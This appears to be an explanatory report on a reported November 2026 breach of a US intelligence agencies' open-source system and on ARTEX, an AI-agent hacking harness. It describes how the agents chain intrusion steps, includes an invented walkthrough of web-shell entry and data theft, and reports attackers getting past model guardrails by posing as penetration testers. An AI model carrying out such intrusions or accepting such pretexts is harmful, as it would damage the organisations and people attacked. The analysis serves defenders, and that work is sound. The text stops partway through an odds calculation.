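# What the November 2026 CIA and ODNI breach shows about AI-automated intrusion into government networks

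## What was breached in November 2026, and what is known about it?

On 24 November 2026, news organisations reported that hackers had broken into an unclassified computer system that three US intelligence agencies use to analyse public information. The agencies are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). Some people close to the matter believe the hackers used ARTEX, a freely available tool that connects an AI model to hacking software and directs the model towards a stated goal. AI agents are AI models that pursue a goal over many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. With ARTEX, they can do much of the intrusion work that once required a person.

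Breaches of unclassified federal systems are fairly common. This one drew attention because of the tool used, and it has fed an argument about whether such tools have changed the danger to government networks or whether the people who pick the targets are still what matters. That argument relies heavily on limited public evidence. The officials who described the breach spoke anonymously, and no technical account of it had appeared by 6 December.

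### The agencies and the system

The CIA gathers intelligence abroad, largely from human sources, and writes assessments for the president and other senior officials. NGA analysts study maps and satellite and aerial imagery to determine what is at a location and what has changed there. Congress created ODNI in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to coordinate the country's intelligence agencies, and it collects little intelligence itself. Jay Clayton, its director at the time of the disclosure, had also just become President Donald Trump's acting cyber director.

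The system that the hackers entered serves open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public or purchasable information. The term is unrelated to open-source software, whose code anyone may read and copy. The two are easy to confuse here because ARTEX, which was reportedly used against the system, is open-source software.

The fullest description of the system comes from a New York Times article, which ran in Singapore's The Straits Times as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The reporters called the system a computer network used to look for intelligence insights in public, unclassified material. Such material can include commercial data sets, social media posts and satellite imagery. Much of it is free to anyone, but some comes from data vendors, and an analyst who combines several vendor data sets can learn a great deal. The reporters did not name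 the system or say which agency runs it.

An unclassified network is one that is not allowed to hold classified information. The US government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret according to the harm that its release would do, and secret and top secret material travels on separate networks. The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, or JWICS, carries top secret traffic. ODNI's *Douglas Cossa bio*, an official career summary, lists JWICS among the services that Cossa oversaw for the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. Engineers keep such networks apart from the public internet, so a hacker who gets into an internet-facing machine needs a second route to reach them, such as an infected storage device or a flaw in the equipment that guards the few permitted connections between networks.

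Unclassified systems are not allowed to hold secret material, and they often connect to the internet. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity trade publication, that networks used for open-source intelligence are hard to secure because they must stay open to the internet to function (Starks, 2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*).

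Unclassified systems can also hold sensitive information. In February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on its Digital Collection System Network, which it described to Congress as unclassified. According to Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the ‘Sophisticated’ Hack of Its Surveillance System* (2026), the network held "law enforcement sensitive information", including the results of pen registers, which record the numbers that a phone dials. The previous summer, The Washington Times (2025) reported a breach of an unclassified website of the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency. The hackers targeted proprietary and personal information that people had submitted in support of CIA programmes.

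### The disclosure of 24 November

The New York Times broke the story on the afternoon of Tuesday 24 November. A local television station had published its own item by 3:48 pm Washington time (Richardson, 2026, *Cybersecurity breach at CIA and Office of the Director of National Intelligence*). The first version of the Times article seems to have been narrower than the later one. Backus and Miller (2026) summarised it for Newsweek shortly after four o'clock in *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*. According to their summary, the affected network belonged to the CIA and ODNI, information at other government agencies had probably been exposed too, and it was unclear who had attacked or how.

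By the evening, the Times reporters were reporting that the CIA and "at least two other spy agencies" had recently discovered a breach that exposed some of their unclassified information, according to the text The Straits Times carried. Two sources identified the other agencies as the NGA and ODNI, and one of those sources said the issue had been resolved. The sources could not say what information the hackers had compromised, but said classified material was not in jeopardy. Some named ARTEX as the tool. Two said early signs pointed to China, though investigators still did not know who was responsible.

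Two specialist outlets confirmed the breach that same evening through their own sources. CyberScoop published at about five o'clock. Starks's source described a disruption with limited exposure, said that the hack "did not involve our classified networks or classified information", and added that no other systems were then at risk. The word "our" suggests that the source worked inside one of the agencies, though Starks did not say so. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) followed about 45 minutes later in Nextgov and its sister publication Defense One. One person familiar with the matter confirmed the breach to DiMolfetta, and a second said that the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. Backus and Miller quote an unnamed Associated Press source to the same effect.

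Sources gave four newsrooms much the same account. The four reports may not be independent, since they resemble each other closely and an official who briefs one reporter often briefs several. There is little reason to doubt that the breach happened, but its extent is less certain, because the people best placed to know how far the hackers got work for the agencies that the hackers embarrassed, and every detail they chose to share was reassuring.

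Officials have said little about the breach. An ODNI official, also unnamed, said, "There have been no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems." WSB-TV's *Hackers breach CIA's unclassified computer system* (2026) carried the statement the next morning. The CIA declined to comment to the Times and to CyberScoop, and the NGA did not answer the Times. However, Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) reports that a CIA official told the Washington Examiner that an unclassified network had suffered a disruption, no classified systems were affected, and the issue was resolved. This is weak evidence because Inquisitr produces its stories with AI tools and was quoting another newspaper. If the quotation is accurate, someone at the CIA privately confirmed a disruption that the agency would not discuss formally.

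The ODNI official denied disruptions to critical capabilities and to classified systems, but did not say whether anyone had copied data from the unclassified system. A disruption is an interruption of service, and hackers can copy an entire database without causing one, which they often prefer. The word "exposed" in the Times article does not establish that data was taken either, because an intruder can have access to information without taking it.

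### After the first reports

On 4 December, the Times reported that officials had grown more confident that hackers linked to China were behind the breach. Officials and outside experts now also connected ARTEX to intrusions at the FBI and the Agriculture Department. According to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of the article, it was still unclear how serious any of the breaches were, or whether the activity went beyond the opportunistic probing seen in earlier years. The CIA again declined to comment. By that evening, neither ODNI nor any of the three agencies named in the article had said publicly who was responsible. Two days later, Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) added nothing about how much the breaches mattered.

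### What has not come out

The reports cited here do not establish when the hackers got in. The Times said only that the CIA and ODNI had "recently" discovered the breach. Two other accounts give more specific timing but are probably no more exact. Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, wrote that the agencies discovered it on 24 November, the day the news broke. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) relays a report in The Independent that hackers struck the CIA shortly after an attack on the FBI in late November. But Trump was already talking about the FBI breach on 21 November, and the date a breach becomes public is weak evidence of when it began.

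The missing dates of entry and discovery matter because much of the alarm about ARTEX concerns speed. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI warning from 13 November, eleven days before the disclosure, that some ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access, meaning administrator-level control, in under three hours. That figure comes from other attacks. Without the dates for the spy agencies' system, nobody outside the investigation can work out how fast the hackers moved or their dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before being discovered.

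The day after the disclosure, ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted that nobody had published how the hackers got in or the catalogue number of any software flaw. Later coverage did not supply either detail. The hackers may have used a known vulnerability, which is a published flaw that usually has a fix, on a system where nobody had installed the fix yet. They may equally have used a stolen password or come in through a supplier. Each would be a quite different failure by the defenders.

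Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* lists what the hackers stole, "if anything", as unknown. If they copied a commercial data set, the loss would be small, because a foreign government could probably buy the same data. A record of analysts' searches would be a much bigger loss. Officials have not said anything that shows which of these, if either, was taken.

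**What traces they left.** After an intrusion, investigators often publish indicators: internet addresses, file fingerprints and patterns of behaviour that other organisations can use to check their own records for the same intruder. None had appeared for this breach when ThreatRoundup wrote. On 30 November the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend federal civilian networks, issued an alert on ARTEX and similar tools. According to IANS, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure, but it named no victims and blamed no country. It also published no indicators or incident details, according to ThreatRoundup's *CISA* (2026). The alert therefore shows that attackers are using tools of this type against government networks, but it cannot be matched to the breach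 of the CIA's system.

### The other incidents of that month

The disclosure landed in a bad fortnight for federal computer systems, and it is easy to run the incidents together.

The best known of these breaches is that of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database through which local, state and federal police share information about criminal suspects. CNN reported that hackers had got into it, and Trump seemed to confirm this in a telephone interview with Fox News on 21 November, saying "it's not good – I don't like that". The next day Clayton tried to calm people down on ABC, saying that such breaches happened often and that the FBI was "dealing with it in the ordinary course". Two days later, the Times revealed the breach of a system that Clayton's office used. Several outlets call the database intrusion the FBI's second of the year. The first was most likely the February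 intrusion into the Digital Collection System Network, although Starks, who counts two at the FBI, does not say which intrusion came first.

Agriculture Department staff discovered an incident in the week before the spy agencies' disclosure and took some internal applications offline, a department employee told the Times. The New York Post later reported that the attack had caused outages in online systems the department uses to pay farmers. That detail comes secondhand through Inquisitr and deserves some caution.

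The Treasury's case is the best documented because its Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) published a notice about it. FinCEN posted the notice on the evening of 24 November, hours after the CIA story, on the website where banks file reports of suspicious transactions. It wrote that an incident had "resulted in unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" and that it had taken some systems offline as a precaution. A spokesperson told Greig (2026), in *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident*, that the FBI and CISA were helping to investigate and that there was so far no evidence of a breach of the database of bank reports or of the one that records who really owns companies. FinCEN gave filers until 30 December, according to Constantin (2026), in *FinCEN hack*. It did not say how the intruders got in, how long they stayed or who they were.

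Otto could not establish whether the FinCEN and CIA incidents were related. Their shared date is weak evidence that they were, because many federal bodies had trouble in 2026. Greig lists the departments of Defense, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture, and the federal bankruptcy courts. On 4 December, officials connected several breaches to ARTEX. Constantin and IANS report that these included the breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department, but they do not list FinCEN's.

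Reports conflict on whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was also breached. Starks describes the CIA breach as the latest in a series of intrusions at US security agencies, including one at the NSA. The Times, in the version carried by The Straits Times, mentions a days-long outage of the NSA's internal classified network in the week before the disclosure, but groups it with disruptions that officials and businesses said were not caused by cyberattacks. An intrusion into a classified NSA network would be far more serious than anything reported about the CIA's system.

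The evidence favours an outage at the NSA over an intrusion. Starks gives no detail about the NSA intrusion beyond a link to a CyberScoop story about outages and resilience. In another CyberScoop article, on the autumn's technology failures, Starks reports the administration's position that cyberattacks were not directly to blame and that hurried repairs to flaws discovered by AI had contributed. The Record, the news site for which Greig writes, also described the NSA's trouble as "internal network disruptions" when it reported on 20 November that normal operations had resumed. Officials could be wrong or hiding something, and CyberScoop may know more than it printed, but the public evidence does not justify listing the NSA among the agencies that hackers breached that month.

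## What is ARTEX, and how does it carry out an intrusion?

ARTEX is a program for penetration testing, which means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Its AI agents do most of the work of a human tester, who runs one hacking program, reads its output and decides what to try next. The same steps work without the owner's permission, and hackers were using ARTEX that way within weeks of its release.

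No technical account of the CIA and ODNI breach is available, so public knowledge of ARTEX comes from security companies and the FBI, which have studied the tool in other attacks.

The main government document is the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning issued on 13 November. It is a FLASH, a short alert that describes the methods and traces of a current threat for network defenders, and it is marked TLP:CLEAR, so anyone may share it. The FBI describes the tool and its risks, then lists in a table what attackers have done with it at each phase of an intrusion. The bureau writes "super intelligence (SI)" where most people would write "AI", which makes ARTEX sound more exotic than it is. The term refers here to models like Claude and DeepSeek, which anyone can pay to use.

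The FBI relied heavily on outside research. It gave numbered references for most of its claims, and Greig notes that its count of exposed ARTEX consoles came from the security company Censys. Because the FBI is often repeating security companies' findings, its agreement with them is weaker confirmation than it seems. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), the FBI's follow-up notice of 5 December, draws more on the bureau's own cases, citing its investigations and reports made to it.

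### The parts and how they fit

ARTEX is a harness, which is software that turns a language model's text into actions and sends back the results. A language model only produces text, so it cannot scan a network or log in to anything without such software. ARTEX has no model of its own, so an operator (the person or group running it) has to connect one.

*ARTEX and beyond* (2026), by Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, gives the clearest description of the design. The operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective in ordinary language. A planner agent breaks the objective into tasks, which worker agents carry out with hacking tools. ARTEX records the machines and weaknesses they find, along with their progress, in a shared graph, a database of linked items.

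Each worker runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a task, a list of available tools and any information it needs from earlier steps. The model replies with the tool to run and the machine to run it on. The harness runs the tool and sends back the output, and the model picks the next step. This continues until the task succeeds or the worker gives up.

The loop may leave a recognisable timing pattern in a victim's records. OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026) mentions a "think-then-act cadence", presumably a pause while the model works and then a burst of activity. The page is a partly machine-written summary of a study by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, so its details are less trustworthy than the study's own.

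The workers need the shared graph because a language model works only from the text it receives with each request, and an intrusion produces far more output than is practical to send every time. If one worker finds a password on a supplier's website, the graph makes it available to another worker testing the email server. The FBI lists the use of newly discovered credentials as a typical sign of attacks by AI agents.

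The hacking tools are mostly old. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, quotes Microsoft researchers as saying that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". Talos names two free programs that harnesses of this type use: nmap, which maps the machines on a network, and nuclei, which checks them for published flaws. Human testers have used both for years.

An operator can add tools to ARTEX through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI models to other software. ARTEX does not include a command-and-control system, the software that attackers use to send orders to computers they have already broken into. Talos found such software, including VShell and AdaptixC2, on the same machines as ARTEX, along with GoPhish, a program for sending deceptive emails. Some operators had evidently assembled a larger kit that included ARTEX.

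Operators run ARTEX from a console, or control screen. Many leave theirs open to the internet, which let Censys count them. Lake (2026), in *ARTEX*, reported 1,465 machines with exposed installations.

### Which models attackers plug in

ARTEX works with models from many companies. The FBI lists Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, as well as DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Grok (from the American company xAI), which it groups as "open-source or Chinese-origin". Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations, and the DeepSeek Flash family dominated.

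The FBI attributes this to capability, price and a lack of guardrails. Price matters more here than in a chatbot conversation because an agent sends a request to the model at every step. An operator may also run many agents against many targets, so small differences in cost per request add up. Some attackers avoid paying by using stolen access. Greig reports that Amazon's investigators described China-linked groups that stole keys to AI services and used them to search for more keys.

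Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The FBI saw none in the DeepSeek models when an attacker presented the work as penetration testing. Any provider would find such requests hard to handle, because legitimate testers and attackers ask for the same things, and the model cannot check whether the network's owner agreed to the test. A provider that refuses all of them loses its security customers. The FBI's finding does not show that American models reliably refuse, and the FBI lists both Claude and GPT among the models ARTEX can use.

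Attackers use the same pretence with their victims. Programs that visit a website usually send a short label identifying themselves, and the FBI found attackers' labels containing words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". A hurried administrator might mistake the traffic for a test that a colleague had arranged.

DeepSeek also publishes models for anyone to download. An operator who runs one on rented or private machines has no account that the company could close. The FBI's finding covers only the installations that investigators found, and more careful groups may choose other models. The finding is also poor evidence of an operator's nationality, since a hacker in any country can use a Chinese model.

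### An invented intrusion

Suppose an operator wants the contract files of a government body called the Coastal Survey Office. The office and the order of events are fictional, but the individual steps mostly follow what the FBI has recorded in real attacks on other organisations.

The operator names the office and asks for its contracts with survey firms. The planner splits this goal into smaller jobs, such as listing every machine the office has on the internet and finding its login pages. Workers check public registration records, scan the machines and request many likely web addresses. In one recorded case, agents made more than 500 such requests. They find the office's main website, its email login and an old portal where survey firms used to submit invoices.

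**The first attempts fail.** One worker tests the main website for flaws and finds nothing useful. Another tries passwords from an old leak on the email login, which rejects them. A conventional attack script might stop here or repeat itself. ARTEX sends the error message back to the model, which can suggest a variation or drop the approach. Microsoft's researchers consider the speed and variety of these attempts the most dependable sign of the tool. It sends many different requests in a short time, and after each attempt it tries a variant or moves to the next stage faster than a person could. It also makes a lot of noise and by default takes no steps to hide. After several failures, the planner turns to the invoice portal.

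**Entry.** Years ago, a programmer left an administrator's password in the code that the portal sends to every visitor's browser. A worker reads the code, finds the password and logs in. It then places a small file called a web shell on the server, which lets an outsider run commands there through a web page.

This is a natural point for the operator to step in, perhaps to check that the portal really belongs to the Coastal Survey Office or to add a remote-control program in case somebody deletes the web shell. The operator might also be away. The FBI writes that ARTEX needs minimal human interaction once the operator has set the objective, and Talos gives a similar account. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a news digest drawing on The Hacker News, reports that people "still pick the targets and supervise the runs". These descriptions are compatible, because supervision could mean approving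 every major step or checking the console once a day. The published accounts do not show which is more common.

The web shell gives the agents only the limited rights of the portal's own account. A worker searches the server and finds a secret key that the office uses to issue login tokens, which show that a user has already signed in. Staff should have replaced the key long ago. The worker uses it to forge an administrator's token, which gives the agents privileged access to the portal and the systems that trust it.

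The agents must then find out what else is on the network. In one real intrusion, ARTEX agents listed more than 110,000 entries in the victim's directory of accounts and machines. They also checked which Windows computers lacked CrowdStrike Falcon, a widely used security program.

The agents fail a second time when they try to reach the office's domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's logins, and security software blocks them. The FBI also recorded agents trying four methods of moving to domain controllers and being stopped by the victim's protection. In the invented case, the planner goes back to the list of unprotected machines and picks a file server.

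**Theft.** A worker searches the file server for contracts, packs them up and sends them to a machine that the operator controls. There is less public evidence for this last stage. The FBI writes that attackers have used ARTEX to automate intrusions "from reconnaissance through data exfiltration" (copying data out of a network). Its example is a set of attacks on South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. But human operators may have chosen and removed that data after the agents got them in. On the day of the FBI's alert, Cisco Talos wrote that harnesses like ARTEX would probably evolve to move through networks and then identify and steal data autonomously, which suggests that they did not yet do so. That is hard to reconcile with Talos's report, elsewhere in the same article, that it had seen "full automation of the attack chain".

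It would make sense for people to stay more involved at this stage. An agent can tell from a server's reply whether a password worked, but it has more trouble deciding which of ten thousand files a foreign intelligence service would want. The operator may also not have included everything that matters in the original goal.

### The weaknesses that ARTEX exploits

The Coastal Survey Office lost its contracts through an old portal, a password in the wrong place and a key nobody had replaced, none of them a sophisticated flaw. The FBI wrote in December that attacks of this kind "rapidly chain together multiple low-level misconfigurations" to gain administrative control. A security team that fixes only the flaws with the highest severity scores could leave the whole chain in place.

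The FBI's list of how ARTEX attackers first got in consists largely of familiar types of mistake in web applications. Examples include SQL injection, in which a website passes what a visitor types to its database and the database runs it as a command, and a data service that requires no login. The list contains no catalogue numbers of published flaws, although known vulnerabilities are an obvious way in because a scanner such as nuclei can quickly check a machine for many of them.

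Defenders can install a fix when a software company publishes one, but no fix arrives from outside when the organisation's own programmers or a contractor wrote the flawed application. Somebody has to find the mistake first, and that means patiently trying many small variations, a task that suits an AI agent.

Attackers often don't need a software flaw because they can log in with leaked or stolen passwords. OffSeq's summary of the Unit 42 study describes many ARTEX attacks that worked this way. The FBI also lists weak administrator passwords as ways in, along with stolen settings for virtual private networks, the encrypted connections that let staff work from home.

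Secrets that belong to programs are especially useful to attackers, partly because a program can't be asked to confirm a login on a phone. For example, a company might let a calendar application read its staff's email, and the application proves its identity with its own secret. Programmers sometimes publish such secrets by accident when they share code on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for them. Agents then acted inside the victims' systems using the compromised applications' identities. The FBI warns that this kind of access blends into normal business activity.

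Many of these mistakes last longer on forgotten systems. The FBI found that ARTEX is particularly good at finding and exploiting systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications. Its examples include supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, sales-support systems, old services and applications that individual business units built for themselves. A human attacker with a week would probably look at only the most promising few, whereas agents can try all of them. The spy agencies' system was deliberately connected to the internet, but no official has suggested that it was neglected.

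The last common route is through a trusted supplier. Organisations give outside companies access to their networks for work such as maintenance and backups, and an intruder who controls the supplier may be able to use that access. The best-known ARTEX case involved ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers. According to Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), a group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-0940 used ARTEX to speed up the attack. Stolen application credentials then let the group target the Microsoft 365 accounts of other organisations.

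How far the group got is less clear. In one version of the FBI's alert, the ConnectWise compromise enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate areas that a cloud service keeps for each customer. The version that JC Post, a local news site in Kansas, reprinted on 19 November as *FBI warning* (2026) refers to "attempted sign-ins" to the same number. The FBI seems to have changed its wording, perhaps to correct an overstatement. An attempted sign-in may fail, so it is safer to read the figure as the number of organisations the attackers tried to enter.

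### Release, withdrawal and copies

An account called Autumn-27 published ARTEX on GitHub in the summer of 2026. According to Greig, The Wall Street Journal identified the account's owner as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The FBI and Cisco Talos date the release to July, while Greig gave August in one article and July in a later one. The FBI estimates that ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, within ten weeks. Li took the code down on 8 October. If the ten weeks ended that day, the release was in the last days of July, which might explain the differing dates.

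The FBI says malicious use of ARTEX had begun by August. Li had said that the tool was for authorised testing within a defined scope. On 8 October, after reports of abuse, he posted a statement on GitHub acknowledging that malicious actors had misused ARTEX and denying responsibility for their crimes. The FBI says the code was removed the same day.

By then the removal could do little, because anyone who had downloaded the code still had a complete working copy. GitHub also makes it easy to create a fork, a separate copy that another programmer can change. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, spoke to several people who were still offering ARTEX for download in late November. The FBI also found archived copies, localised versions and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. Greig reports that at least one Chinese company sells access to a version of the tool, which may be ARTEX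 PRO. ThreatRoundup relays one count of exposed consoles, most of which first appeared after the takedown.

ARTEX's capabilities may vary from copy to copy. A fork may have different tools and default behaviour from Li's original, and a group with good programmers can rewrite any part it wants to change. For instance, ARTEX does not try to hide by default, but a group could change that. Microsoft's researchers found that attackers already change the internet addresses and identifying labels that their copies use.

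ARTEX is one of several similar tools. Talos describes Hephaestus, which an operator can control entirely through the messaging app Telegram, and PentAGI, which displays the agents' progress in a web page. According to OffSeq, Unit 42 found more than twice as many machines running another, CyberStrikeAI, as running ARTEX. The FBI called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" and published features to help investigators tell it from other tools. One is the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to a website, though an operator can easily change that label.

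## How strong is the evidence that ARTEX was used and that China was behind it?

The statement that China used ARTEX to hack the CIA combines three claims: that the hackers used ARTEX, that they were linked to China, and that the Chinese state directed them. Each claim needs different evidence. Traces on a victim's machines may identify the tool, but they rarely identify the person running it and almost never show who gave that person orders.

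A careful attribution, or judgement of who carried out an attack, includes a stated degree of confidence. By 6 December, anonymous US officials had attributed the breach to China-linked hackers using ARTEX but had not published their evidence. No official in the coverage cited here claimed that Beijing ordered the intrusion.

### From "initial signs" to "quite confident"

On 24 November, investigators did not yet know who was responsible, but two of the Times's sources said that "some initial signs, including the use of Artex" suggested China, according to the text in The Straits Times. ARTEX was the only sign they described. The suspicion of China therefore rested at least partly on the identification of ARTEX, so the two are not independent pieces of evidence.

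Ten days later, the officials were more confident. The Times's 4 December article, quoted in Political Wire's *China Hacked Several U.S. Agencies* (2026), called hackers tied to China "most likely responsible" for several recent intrusions. According to Inquisitr, officials were "quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers had broken into the spy agencies' open-source intelligence system. They were less sure about the other victims. Constantin, citing "some officials and experts", writes that China-linked hackers using ARTEX "also look likely" to have hit the FBI's crime database and the Agriculture Department. YAC News' *China-linked hackers suspected of using AI to breach CIA, FBI* (2026) adds that some of the intrusions were still unconfirmed.

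These phrases are hard to turn into numbers. In ODNI's standards for written assessments, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 80 per cent, and analysts must state separately how confident they are in the underlying evidence. Officials speaking to a reporter don't have to follow those standards, so one might use "most likely" to mean 60 per cent and another to mean 95 per cent.

Headline writers dropped much of the caution in the articles. Political Wire's headline blames China itself, while the sentence quoted beneath it blames hackers tied to China. The word "Operatives" in PYMNTS's *US Officials Link Recent CIA and FBI Hacks to Chinese Operatives* (2026) suggests government agents, but the article's summary refers to "China-affiliated hackers". AsiaOne ran a Reuters story as *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), but the reporters wrote only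 that such hackers were "suspected". All of these articles summarise the same Times report, so they are not independent confirmations.

The summaries do not explain what made officials more confident. Investigators may have found a server that a known Chinese group had used before, or the NSA may have intercepted a conversation about the breach. Either would be much better evidence than the choice of tool. Investigators may instead have noticed ARTEX at the FBI and the Agriculture Department and concluded that one campaign was under way, which would be weaker evidence.

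Officials also have a motive to blame China, because an agency looks less careless if it lost data to a hostile state than to an amateur with free software. But blaming Beijing was not an obvious way to please President Trump, who played down Chinese espionage on Fox News, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us".

### Did the hackers use ARTEX?

On 24 November, some of the Times's sources believed that ARTEX was used and that China was behind the breach. *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies* (Bosch, 2026) reported on 4 December that officials held the same belief about the CIA, FBI and Agriculture Department intrusions. The FBI's public alert on ARTEX did not connect the tool to the breaches of US agencies or attribute those breaches to China, as Pavithran notes in *US agency breaches raise alarm*. But the alert came out before the spy agencies' breach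 was disclosed, so the omission is only weak evidence against either claim.

Investigators would have started with the logs of the breached system. A web server usually records the time, source address and requested page for each request, so ARTEX's fast, varied bursts of requests would stand out. According to Greig, Microsoft's researchers also told defenders that ARTEX sometimes transmits "distinctive characteristics" of its built-in hacking tools.

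None of these signs is unique to ARTEX. Human testers use the same built-in tools, and other harnesses send requests just as fast. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives defenders a single set of advice for ARTEX and similar frameworks, which suggests that they have much in common. Logs could therefore make it almost certain that an AI agent was at work but leave it quite unclear which harness was directing it. An ARTEX console on a server the attackers controlled would be better evidence that ARTEX was used, especially if the victim appeared in its records.

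The officials' claim is still credible. They have access to the logs, the FBI had already published features for recognising ARTEX, and officials repeated the claim after ten more days of investigation. If they are wrong, they probably mistook a similar harness for ARTEX. That mistake would hardly affect the argument about AI-automated intrusion, but it would remove one of the original reasons for suspecting China.

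### How much did the AI do unaided?

Even proof that ARTEX was used would not show how much of the work its agents did alone. Suppose a victim's logs show 400 varied requests in two minutes, then nothing for forty minutes, then a second burst using a stolen password. The logs would look the same whether the operator spent the gap reading the results and typing a new instruction, the agents were busy with another victim, or the model provider's service was slow.

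The speed of the requests is good evidence that software sent them, because a person couldn't type 400 in two minutes. But speed reveals little about who chose the target, approved the next step or decided which files to take.

The attackers' machines can hold better evidence. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed prompt logs that Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers. A prompt log records what a person asked an AI model to do. These logs came from the commercial AI tools Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, not from ARTEX. An investigator can use such a log to see whether somebody typed one broad goal and left the model to work alone, or corrected it every few minutes.

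The company that supplies the model may also have records. Anthropic or OpenAI could search a customer's account for requests that match an intrusion. US investigators would find it much harder to get this help from DeepSeek. If the operator ran a downloaded model, no AI company would have records of its use.

Officials told the Times that AI had most likely let the hackers carry out several intrusions in quick succession, according to Constantin. But in the coverage cited here, officials did not say which steps of the intrusion into the spy agencies' system AI agents carried out or how often a person intervened.

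### From the tool to the country

The nationality of ARTEX's developer is weak evidence of who uses the tool now. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers had counted 8,427 exposed consoles by internet address, about 90 per cent of which first appeared after the developer withdrew the code. The tool had therefore spread far beyond its first users by the time of the breach. The count does not equal the number of attackers, because one operator can use several addresses and some consoles must belong to legitimate testers.

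Criminals also use ARTEX. In October a financially motivated group that Microsoft calls Storm-3358 began using it against financial companies, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). BushidoToken's *Top Ransomware Gangs & AI Pentesting Tools* (2026) reports that researchers at CtrlAltIntel have seen a small extortion group called WhiteArmor using it. It also links to CrowdStrike's study of ARTEX attacks on South Korea's financial sector. CrowdStrike identified the tool but could not name the group or country behind the attacks, which it attributes to an "unknown threat actor".

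Government-backed groups also use ARTEX. On 25 November, the day after the spy agencies' breach became public, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups that had used the tool to speed up work they already did, such as searching networks and attacking passwords. The best known is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group. US agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, reportedly gaining access to communications from the phones of Trump and Vice President JD Vance.

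The use of ARTEX isn't enough to identify China as the attacker, because Microsoft's list of six groups that have used it also includes two North Korean groups and a criminal one. Microsoft names established Chinese groups "Typhoon" and North Korean groups "Sleet", and its list includes Salt Typhoon, Crystal Typhoon, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet. The third Chinese group is Storm-0940, which carried out the ConnectWise attack that Greig attributes to Chinese state-backed hackers, and the criminal group is Storm-3358. Six groups are too few to show how common ARTEX is in each country.

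CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another Chinese group using ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model to attack high-value targets. The campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to Kapko's *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (2026).

Chinese hackers therefore have the tool and use it for spying. Neither Microsoft's findings nor CrowdStrike's show that any of these groups were inside the spy agencies' system. Pavithran makes the same point about Microsoft's report on a China-aligned group that targeted hundreds of organisations.

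Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the Times that when a better hacking tool appears, China's hackers are "often some of the first hackers to deploy it". If so, the use of ARTEX would have been stronger evidence of Chinese involvement in the weeks after its release than by late November, when criminals and North Koreans also had it.

### What finding ARTEX is worth

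How strongly the use of ARTEX implicates China depends on how much more often China-linked hackers use it than other hackers do. Nobody has published those rates for intrusions into government networks. The following numbers are invented to show how the reasoning works.

Suppose that 60 per cent of China-linked intrusions and 30 per cent of all other intrusions involve ARTEX. Before looking for the tool, an investigator thinks there is an even chance that China-linked hackers were responsible. Out of 200 such cases, 100 would be China-linked. ARTEX would turn up in 60 of those and in 30 of the other 100. If the investigator finds ARTEX, the chance that the hackers were China-linked rises from 50 per cent to 60 in 90, or 67 per cent.

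The same calculation is shorter with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after finding ARTEX = odds before × (rate among China-linked intrusions ÷ rate among others)

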